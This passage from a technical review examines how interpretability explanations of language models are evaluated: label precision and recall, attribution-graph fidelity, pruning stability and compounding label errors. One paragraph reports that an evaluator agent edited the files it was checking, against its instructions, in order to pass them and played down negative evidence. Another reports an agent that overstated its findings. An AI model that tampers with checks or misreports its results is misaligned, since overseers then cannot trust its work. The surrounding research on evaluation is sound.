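The model receives the true results at α = 0 and only shuffled ones at α = 1. Suppose a head's attention to four tokens is 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and the shuffled copy is 0.06, 0.80, 0.04 and 0.10. At α = 0.5 the mixture is 0.43, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.07, so the false peak at the second token is already slightly higher than the true peak at the first.

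Accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7. Beyond that it fell substantially for both the agent and the baseline, and other random seeds gave similar results. Memory alone can't explain the drop, because a model that didn't use the evidence would have scored the same at every value of α.

The flat stretch is harder to interpret. Memory could explain it, but so could ordinary inference. If each prompt is shuffled separately, the false peak moves from prompt to prompt while the true one stays in place, so comparing ten prompts can still reveal the true peak. The fall doesn't rule out memory either, because the model might have abandoned an answer it remembered when it saw misleading results. Testing the model on a circuit that researchers had finished but not yet published when it was trained would give clearer evidence.

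### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no expert. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the network's behaviour nearly unchanged. An attention head has two sets of weights that can be swapped separately. The KQ weights determine which tokens it attends to, and the OV weights determine what it copies from them. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

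dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it is the average distance, over 40 prompts, between the network's next-token predictions before and after the swap.

The silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For one head it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 scores 0.67. If someone moved it to that other group, it would score −0.67. The score for a grouping is the average over all its heads.

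| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | One pass, average | Correlation with expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

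(The task about years is missing, presumably because all its heads share one published role.)

The experts' groups did better than random ones on every task, which suggests the distance reflects real structure. The last column is Kendall's τ, which shows whether groupings with better silhouette scores also agree better with the experts. A value of 0.74 means the two measures rank about 87% of pairs of groupings the same way, if there are no ties. The relationship is clear for GPT-2 Small, moderate or weak for three other tasks, and absent for Pythia.

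The experts' scores are low in absolute terms, and for colours they are no better than the baseline's. Either the heads in the published groups don't share a function very closely, or swapping weights is a crude test of whether they do. The second is quite possible, since two heads in different layers might do the same job on differently arranged information, in which case swapping their weights would break both. The random groups are also a weak comparison. They match the sizes of the systems' groups, but Claude grouped heads separately at each token position, and a random grouping that did the same might score much higher.

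The larger limitation is that the silhouette score, like circuit faithfulness, does not measure whether the descriptions are accurate. It can support the claim that certain heads belong together, but not a claim about what they do. It also covers only attention heads, not MLP layers.

### Scoring the research instead of the answer

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, score the investigation. Their evaluator, an agent built on Claude Code, receives the research plan, code, data and report, and fills in a checklist of yes-or-no items under three headings:

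- **Coherence.** Do the conclusions match the recorded results, and did the code follow the plan?
- **Reproducibility.** Does the code run, and does a fresh session that can't see the report get the same results to within 5%?
- **Generalisability.** Does the finding hold for at least one example on a new model and on new data?

The evaluation covered 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents produced 20 of them, 10 by repeating published studies and 10 by pursuing open questions. The other 10 were human-written code repositories. More than 90% failed at least one item on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence.

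Replication scoring would probably reward one of the failures. An agent had to find the circuit for the Mary and John sentences, and reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But in its own test the circuit retained −4.2% of the network's preference for the right name, which means the circuit by itself made the wrong name slightly more likely. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was relying on papers it remembered. In a study of acronyms, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that the code used only the first 20 examples. That omission counts against the report, even though rerunning the code on all the examples gave a higher correlation of 0.72.

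Three of the researchers filled in the same checklists by hand, one per project, taking an average of 2.2 hours on each. They agreed with the evaluator on more than 80% of items. Versions of the evaluator that had no access to the code or couldn't run it agreed with them only about 45% of the time, largely because they failed too many items. The full evaluator caught 67 of the 87 failures the humans found, and reported 51 that the humans did not.

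The evaluator's overall agreement with the humans is less impressive than the number of problems it caught. If these counts refer to checklist items, it disagreed with the humans on 71 items, missing 20 problems they flagged and flagging 51 they didn't. An evaluator that passed everything would have disagreed on 87. Some of the 51 are probably matters of interpretation. For example, the evaluator and the humans agreed only 30–40% of the time on whether code was redundant. The humans still rated the evaluator's reasoning above 4.7 out of 5.

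In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking, against its instructions, so it could justify a pass. It also tended to play down negative evidence when the checklist was ambiguous. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and counted an item as passed only if it passed in all three runs.

One item comes close to checking labels, because it covers whether the tests confirm that every component behaves as described in the plan. But the original researcher chose those tests, so a head could pass because of an ablation whose result would also fit a different label.

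## What makes a label wrong, and how often labels are wrong

A label is wrong for a particular use if it leads the reader to a false claim that the explanation depends on, so the same label can be good enough for one explanation and wrong for another. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma-2-9B that seems to be active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. The label "words that start with 'sta'" would be good enough for an explanation of how the model writes about Stanford. On the Dallas prompt, which contains "state", it would lead the reader to wrongly expect the feature to be active.

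A label can also be true but too general. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 expert-labeled features from two small models. About 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labeled "plural nouns". The experts' notes show that some of these 101 respond mainly in algebra or scientific writing, and that others predict words like "are". The shared label is adequate if the explanation only has to establish that the network registers a plural. If the explanation gives two of these features different jobs, readers can't tell them apart by the label. The 82% is not an error rate, because features in different layers or models can share a label harmlessly.

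### Kinds of error

A label is too broad if it covers cases where the component is inactive. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the data, a language model will probably label the feature "Tom". The label will then get a perfect score, because the data contains no counterexample.

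A label is too narrow if the component is also active on things the label leaves out. GPT-4 labeled one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". But Huang, Geiger and colleagues found in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) that the neuron was about as active on words for large changes, such as "drastic" and "enormous". Some labels are both too broad and too narrow. Another neuron had the label "days of the week", but it was active on days only when they followed the word "on", and it was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on".

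Some labels fit only a component's strongest activations because the language model that wrote them was shown only those. EleutherAI found that such labels did worse than labels based on examples from the whole range of activations.

Other labels are right about what activates a component but wrong about its effect. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature that is active on "on" and certain verbs, and that mainly produces phrases like "based on" and "the basis of". A reader who knew only what activates the feature would have trouble guessing this effect.

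A label may also be wrong because it names only one of the things a component responds to. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that reacts strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words. An explanation that labels this feature "each" will be wrong whenever one of those other words activates it.

Finally, a label can be right in general but wrong on a particular prompt. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found a feature labelled "diseases and conditions" that was active on a sentence about infectious diseases in English, Russian, and Serbian written in Cyrillic, but not active when the same Serbian sentence was written in Latin letters. Another feature, labelled "emergency preparedness", was active on a sentence about negotiations with prisoners, which has little to do with the label.

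### Precision and recall

Two numbers separate the first two kinds of error:

precision = (texts that fit the label and activate the component) / (texts that fit the label)

recall = (texts that fit the label and activate the component) / (texts that activate the component)

A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

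F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a tester has 100 short texts, and a feature is active on 20 of them. Most of those 20 mention Texas or one of its cities.

| Label | Texts that fit the label | Of these, texts that activate the feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states and their cities | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Dallas | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
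| Cities in the American South | 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Texas and its cities | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

These numbers depend on which texts the tester chooses. If the tester adds 30 texts about other states, none of which activates the feature, the precision of the first label falls from 0.40 to 0.25, although neither the feature nor the label has changed.

Huang and colleagues use this point to explain how a bad label can get an excellent score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If half of the texts that fit the label mention 2001, its precision is 0.50. But the original simulation score for GPT-4's labels used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five at random. The label loses marks only if a random text happens to mention 2001. If one text in a thousand does, the chance of at least one among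 five is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

so the label would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

### GPT-4's labels for neurons

In 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of the published labels reached. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. The researchers also collected text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label, to find activations that the label missed.

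The labels had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. So even among the highest-scoring labels, the neuron did not activate on about a third of what the label described, and the label left out half of what activated the neuron. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.

The test counted any activity above zero, so a label that described only strong activations lost marks for every weak one. These figures probably overstate the error for an explanation that relies only on strong activations. The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores. A relationship would be hard to detect because all the simulation scores were above 0.8, but choosing a label that scored 0.95 over one that scored 0.85 would probably not have helped.

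In the second test, the researchers treated labels as causal claims. They chose concepts that many labels mention, such as numbers and locations, and tasks that depend on those concepts, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They then ran interchange interventions on the neurons whose labels best matched each concept.

On most tasks, these neurons did about as well as the same number of random ones. Those with labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by measuring their activity on the relevant words did much better than both the labelled and the random ones, so neurons with the right effects existed, but choosing by label missed them. Relying on single neurons was also part of the problem, since Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping just one changed the output in the predicted way.

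### Labels for features

More recent work mostly tests features. Puri and colleagues scored labels for 1,000 random components at a time on four measures, all with a maximum of 1:

- Clarity measures whether texts that a language model writes from the label activate the component more than random texts do.
- Responsiveness makes the same comparison between existing texts that express the concept and texts that don't.
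- Purity measures whether strong activations occur only on the concept.
- Faithfulness measures how far changing the component's activity can increase the share of the model's outputs that express the concept.

The table gives averages for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts features and their labels.

| Components and source of labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
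|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Features from a set of 16,000, Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| The same set, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Features from a set of 65,000, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Bad labels are not the only cause of the low faithfulness scores. A component may affect the output only in combination with others, and the measure misses components that suppress a concept. In a separate comparison, labels based on the words a feature promotes scored 0.29, while labels based on what activates it scored 0.21. Describing a feature's effect therefore helps, but most of the shortfall remains.

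Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian to measure how often features stop responding when only the form of a sentence changes. Serbian was useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne selected features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose labels describe content instead of spelling or language. The table shows how often such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

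| Layer | English paraphrase | Other Russian version | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The selection favours English and Russian because every feature had already responded to the sentence in both languages. It doesn't favour either Serbian script, so the difference between the last two columns is more reliable. Karne suggests that the model has seen less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script. Activity was measured only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was inactive there may have been active earlier.

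Karne's own check of 60 misses shows that these percentages aren't rates of wrong labels. In 92% of the misses, the label fit the feature's strongest examples at least partly. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other 42%, the feature had responded to the English and Russian versions for some reason the label doesn't cover. So in some misses the feature failed to respond to its labelled concept, and in others the label was already incomplete.

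Dugan and colleagues got more encouraging results from an informal check. They had language models turn some of their labels into search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of the labels were almost perfect, with an F1 of at least 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Many of these features respond to a particular word or punctuation mark, which is probably easier to describe than an abstract concept.

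They also tested whether labels were good enough for a practical use. Their detector of AI-written text adds up weighted features, so they know how each feature should affect the verdict. They gave a language model one label at a time and had it rewrite texts to remove only what the label described. On academic peer reviews, the verdict moved in the expected direction for 89–99% of the features whose labels scored above 0.7, depending on the version of the detector. On a mixed collection of texts, it did so for only 60–81%. Rewriting changes other features too, so the labels may not have caused all the failures, but a score above 0.7 was clearly a less reliable sign of a usable label on the more varied texts.

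### Experts and automatic scores

Kim and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgement on the 16,384 features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three experts used an interactive system to sort the features into five categories:

- the labels describe the feature well;
- the labels miss a pattern on the surface of the text, such as a shared prefix;
- the labels miss a pattern in the context, such as the topic;
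- the feature has no coherent pattern;
- two features divide one concept arbitrarily, as with "sta" and "state".

According to the three experts' results, 45–51% of the features had good labels and 43–46% had no coherent pattern, so no short label could have been right for them. These percentages are rough because each expert assigned a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their choices sorted the rest.

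To check the results, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 independently judged the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. The researcher then chose a final answer for each. The comparison used macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores with fixed thresholds | 0.36 |
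| One expert, with the classifier filling the gaps | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert's own choices only | 0.60–0.65 |
| Three experts together | 0.62 |

The experts' own choices were much better than the automatic scores, but the classifier lost most of that advantage. The group did better than a single expert with the classifier mainly because at least one person had examined each feature in the test. The reference answers reflect one researcher's reading of the categories. The system was also designed to send the experts many ambiguous features, so all the methods might do better on typical ones.

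The automatic method put 58% of the features with no coherent pattern into the "good label" category, which is the most worrying error for anyone who filters labels by score. It correctly identified 10% of these features, while experts working with the classifier identified 67–87%.

### Why a score is not a probability

It is tempting to read an average label score of 0.8 as "80% of the labels are right". Suppose the score is balanced accuracy, which averages a reader's accuracy on texts that activate the component and on texts that don't, so guessing scores 0.5. An average of 0.8 could mean that every label scores 0.8. If the explanation needs labels that score at least 0.9, none of them is good enough. But it could also mean that 60% of the labels are perfect and 40% are useless:

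0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

The average is the same in both cases, but in one no label is right and in the other most are. A correlation is even less like a probability, since it isn't a proportion.

A score also depends on how the test works. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model sees a label and a text with some words marked, and decides whether the marked words fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in Neuronpedia's tests for GPT-2, texts that don't activate the feature have an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for texts that do. A rule that only counts marks, and is given the number of marks that inactive texts get, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the labels. A version that infers the pattern from the marks still scored higher than the language models on 500 new features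 (0.902 compared with 0.844), but the result on a small sample from Gemma was unclear.

This doesn't mean the labels are worthless. The language models don't seem to have relied on the number of marks, and Chen found no evidence that published rankings of features are wrong. In a different test, on ordinary text, predictions from the real labels had an average correlation of 0.331 with the features' activity, compared with 0.013 for shuffled labels. But a rule that never reads the label gets 0.97 on the test that produced the score of 0.84, so 0.84 can hardly be the probability that a label is right.

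To turn scores into probabilities, researchers first need to define what counts as right for the explanation at hand, and on which inputs. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) supplies part of this by defining a label's score as its accuracy over a stated population and showing how to estimate it without bias. For the Dallas account, the population might be all prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing some city. Researchers then need a sample of labels that a more trustworthy test has marked right or wrong, so they can find out how often each kind passes the cheaper test. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a label is right if it passes:

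P(right | pass) = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of all labels that are right, h is the share of right labels that pass, and f is the share of wrong labels that pass.

Kim and colleagues' automatic method passed 84% of the features with good labels and 58% of those with no coherent pattern. As a rough illustration, if these were the only two kinds of feature and were equally common, a pass would raise the probability that a label is right from 50% to only 59%. If 90% of the labels were right to begin with, a pass would raise the probability from 90% to 93%. The final probability depends mostly on π, the share of labels that were right before the test, which can't be determined from label scores alone.

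The marked sample also has to resemble the labels in the explanation. A circuit's author picks components that affect the answer, often prefers those with meaningful descriptions, and may keep the best of 20 candidate labels, as Arora and colleagues did. A conversion based on random features and ordinary labels might not hold for labels chosen this way.

### The errors that matter most in a circuit

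An attribution graph shows only features that are active on its prompt, so the reader already knows that a feature is active and needs the label to understand why. Of the two measures above, recall is closer to what the reader needs, because it is the share of a component's activations that the label covers. If a component has several functions, its label may mislead the reader by describing one that the component isn't performing on this prompt.

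High recall isn't enough either. In the invented example, "US states and their cities" covers every activation, but it is too vague to support the claim that the feature distinguishes Texas from California. Low precision does less harm if the explanation covers only one prompt and the label is specific enough for that prompt. But it misleads people who apply the explanation to new prompts, perhaps in another language.

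Labels that fit only a feature's strong activations are another risk, because a weakly active feature can still matter a lot in an attribution graph if its connections are strong.

Circuit explanations are probably most vulnerable to errors about effects, because every arrow in a diagram claims that one component affects another. For example, Zahedi and colleagues read two copies of "Texas" in Gemma-3-4B. The label correctly describes the content of both, but the network computes the capital only from the copy at the city's name.

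Automatic labeling often ignores evidence that would catch such errors. Patel and colleagues' method for grouping and labeling features ignores each feature's layer, position in the prompt and connections to other features, though people who trace circuits by hand use much of this information. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions based on both what activates a feature and what outputs it promotes performed best when tested on both.

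A tester can also check a label on small variations of the prompt. If the "Texas" label is right, the group should stay active when the tester replaces "Dallas" with "Houston" and become inactive when the tester replaces it with "Oakland". This checks only what activates the group, not how the group affects the answer.

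## Errors present before any label is written

An explanation can label every component correctly and still be wrong about the network. The labels describe an attribution graph. Researchers compute this graph on a modified copy of the network, then delete most of the graph.

### A stand-in for the network

The features in Anthropic's graphs come from a cross-layer transcoder, a trained set of units that replaces the original model's MLP layers to form a replacement model. Each feature reads a token's vector at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

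Ameisen and colleagues tested an 18-layer research model and found that the replacement model built with their largest transcoder, which has 10 million features, agreed with the original on the most likely next token in about 50% of cases. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement might be higher on easier text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using a different transcoder and different prompts.

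The graphs come from a corrected version, the local replacement model, which researchers build separately for each prompt. It keeps the attention patterns and normalisation from the original model's run on that prompt, and adds back the transcoder's error at each layer and token. These corrections guarantee that its output matches the original's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

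### What the graph leaves out

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node feeds into other nodes but has no inputs, so nobody can trace it back any further. In one example, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph showed features related to the refusal but not what had activated them.

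Fixed attention patterns leave a different gap, because the graph can show that information moved between two tokens but not why the model attended there. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where option B was 1945. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)". That label may be accurate, but an explanation based on it leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features affect the answer.

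Graphs also omit inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because its "can't answer" features are inactive.

The last loss comes from pruning. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable without losing important paths.

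### Two scores for the unexplained part

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both ignore the signs of the edge weights and scale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If the matrix A holds the scaled weights and I is the identity matrix, then

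B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other.

The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the input tokens to the output without starting at an error node:

replacement = (influence of tokens) / (influence of tokens + influence of error nodes)

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node, it takes the share of the input that doesn't come from error nodes, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence:

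completeness = Σ (influence of node × share of its input not from errors) / Σ (influence of node)

Here is a small invented graph for the Dallas prompt. The answer itself counts as having an influence of 1.

| Node | Inputs | Influence on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, "Austin" | "say Austin" 0.7, "Texas" 0.2, error 0.1 | 1 |
| "say Austin" | "Texas" 0.5, "say a capital" 0.3, error 0.2 | 0.7 |
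| "Texas" | token "Dallas" 0.8, error 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55 |
| "say a capital" | token "capital" 0.9, error 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |

The tokens' influence is 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.21 × 0.9 ≈ 0.63. The error nodes account for the other 0.37, so the replacement score is 0.63. The completeness score is

(1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.21 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.7 + 0.55 + 0.21) ≈ 0.85

Errors supply at most a fifth of any node's input, but they enter at every step and together account for more than a third of the influence on the answer.

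Pruned nodes count as errors too. Removing "say a capital" from this graph lowers the replacement score to 0.44 and completeness to 0.75. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a real prompt about an acronym:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The replacement score is more revealing than the completeness score. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement, while transcoders whose features write only to their own layer scored 0.37. Their completeness scores were nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) found a similar pattern after editing a single fact in a model without retraining the transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by only 0.06.

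Newer transcoders still leave much unexplained. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, report averages of 0.617 and 0.902 for their best method on Qwen3-8B-Base. The method with the second-highest replacement score had the worst reconstruction of the four they compared, which they attribute to its larger number of active features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph made of the network's own neurons automatically gets a replacement score of 1, but such a graph needs many more nodes.

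### A perfect score with a missing step

A transcoder can also reproduce a network without error and still get the steps wrong. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced both layers on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A graph of this transcoder would have no error nodes and no second step, although the real network can't compute the answer without its second-layer neuron.

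Training encourages this because it penalises active features but adds very little penalty when a feature that is already active writes to another layer. One commenter wanted to see unfamiliar inputs on which the transcoder and the network disagree, and said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. But an explanation that lists the steps is wrong here even if every prediction is correct.

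It is less certain that the same thing happens in language models, because nobody knows their true circuits and the evidence is indirect. In Gemma-2-2B, Lange and colleagues found that nearly all the contributions to the top answer came from cross-layer features in the first two layers, whereas single-layer transcoders spread them across the network. The shortcut in the Dallas graphs may therefore be real, or it may be two steps that the transcoder merged into one. The tests on the Texas features support the two-step path, but the shortcut needs a separate test.

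### Whether interventions match

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs against the original network by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence predicted by the graphs was 0.72. The comparison ignored signs, so a feature could lower another's activity when the graph predicted an increase and still count as agreeing with the graph.

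The second test covered the local replacement model as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in this model and the original, with attention held fixed in both, and compared how the activations shifted at each later layer. One layer after the change, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew with every layer. The directions diverged gradually, but the sizes of the shifts could become very wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect the fixed normalisation is the cause. They describe the predictions as reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers after it.

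Their case studies look better than this, partly because those tests were easier. They usually changed whole groups of features, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and picked the layers where the effect was largest. An arrow between nearby layers therefore has more support than a claim that an early feature drives the answer through a long series of steps.

### The analyst's settings

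Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measured how much of a graph depends on the pruning thresholds. The method prunes one graph under B different settings and gives each edge e a stability score:

s(e) = (number of settings that keep e) / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the core. Parekh calls the other edges "contingent" if at least half of the settings keep them, and "noise" if fewer do.

With three settings, only 2.5% of the edges that appeared in any graph appeared in all of them and formed the core, while 73% were classed as noise. Each setting kept every edge that the stricter ones kept, so the core was just the strictest graph, and the noise was the edges that only the loosest setting kept. Those edges may be weak but real.

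A more informative experiment used nine settings, some of which kept few nodes but many of their edges, while others did the reverse. Parekh compared the resulting graphs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two graphs share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. For two graphs of equal size, 0.33 means that about half of each graph's edges are missing from the other, so two people who start from the same graph but choose different settings could easily publish noticeably different diagrams.

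The core does seem to contain much of what determines the output. Parekh copied activations from a prompt with a different answer into the core's nodes, which moved the output towards that answer 57% as much as copying them into all the nodes did. For the same number of random nodes, the figure was 20%. But an edge's stability had a correlation of only 0.29 with an approximate measure of the effect of removing it, so stability is a poor guide to how important a single edge is.

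Parekh varied only the thresholds and used one transcoder for each model. Changing the transcoder can also alter a graph's shape. On a prompt about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with single-layer ones.

### The choice of prompts

Researchers find many circuits by averaging over a set of prompts instead of tracing one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that such a circuit is a statistical estimate and should come with a measure of uncertainty. For each prompt about Mary and John, they computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small. The effects often varied greatly between prompts, and estimates from a popular fast approximation varied even more relative to their average.

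Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to test how the choice of prompts changes a circuit. They repeatedly drew a new set of prompts from the original set, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search again. Suppose a connection matters in only one prompt out of ten. A new set of ten would leave out that prompt with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the connection would be missing from about a third of the circuits. They found that circuits also changed substantially with the wording of the prompts and the settings of the search. This instability is separate from the problem in their earlier work on XOR, where several explanations fit the same network equally well.

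Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three kinds of variation, which need different responses:

- **New prompts of the same kind.** Part of this variation comes from the search method. Their improved method found circuits that overlapped at least as much between samples as those from the standard method, and often more.
- **New wording.** In GPT-2 Small, circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but there was almost no overlap between the groups. More data can't fix this, because the network really does use different parts.
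- **Different scores on single prompts.** A circuit that is faithful on average can score terribly on some prompts. Wu and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because faithfulness is a ratio. If a circuit misses the network's behaviour by 0.1, the relative error is 10% when the behaviour measures 1, but 200% when it measures 0.05.

The second result is the most serious for written explanations, because a circuit averaged over both groups of templates might not describe what the network does on either group.

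### What a writer can report

Much of this information is cheap to include. Pruning a graph under several settings and comparing the results added only 5.5% to the running time in Parekh's experiments. With invented numbers, an account of the Dallas prompt could then say:

The links from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to "say Austin" appear under all nine pruning settings, while the direct link from Dallas to Austin appears under four. Error nodes supply 20% of the input to "say Austin". The graph does not explain why the model attends to "Dallas".

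The writer should count links between the groups named in the explanation, not between single features. Two settings might keep different Texas features, so the two graphs could have no feature-level edge in common even though both contain the arrow from Dallas to Texas. The groups have to stay the same across settings, or the writer could redraw them until an arrow looks stable.

All the pruning settings are applied to the same graph, so a step that the transcoder skipped will be missing from every pruned version. Building a second graph with a different type of transcoder can reveal some of these omissions. If "Texas" appears in only one graph, the writer can report the disagreement and test the step in the original network. Repeating the analysis with a reworded question would show whether the account describes how the network finds capitals or only how it completes this sentence.

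## The chance that a chain of labels is right

An explanation can be probably wrong as a whole even if each of its labels is probably right. The simplest argument for this has four premises:

1. The story needs n labels.
2. Each label is right with the same probability, p.
3. The errors are independent, so one wrong label doesn't affect the chance that another is wrong.
4. A single wrong label makes the story false.

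If all four hold, the story is right with probability pⁿ. The values of p in this table are illustrations.

| p | 2 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

For an explanation with ten labels to be right 80% of the time, the chance p that each label is right must be 0.8^(1/10), or about 0.978. A labeller who is wrong 10% of the time would have to cut that error rate to about 2%. Even 0.9 is a generous estimate of p, given that experts found good labels for only about half of the features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B.

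*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to tasks in which a language model has to get every step right. The chance of success falls to s at a length of about ln(s) / ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, that gives six labels at p = 0.9 and 68 at p = 0.99, so a small improvement in accuracy adds the most length when labels are already good.

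### What to count and what to multiply

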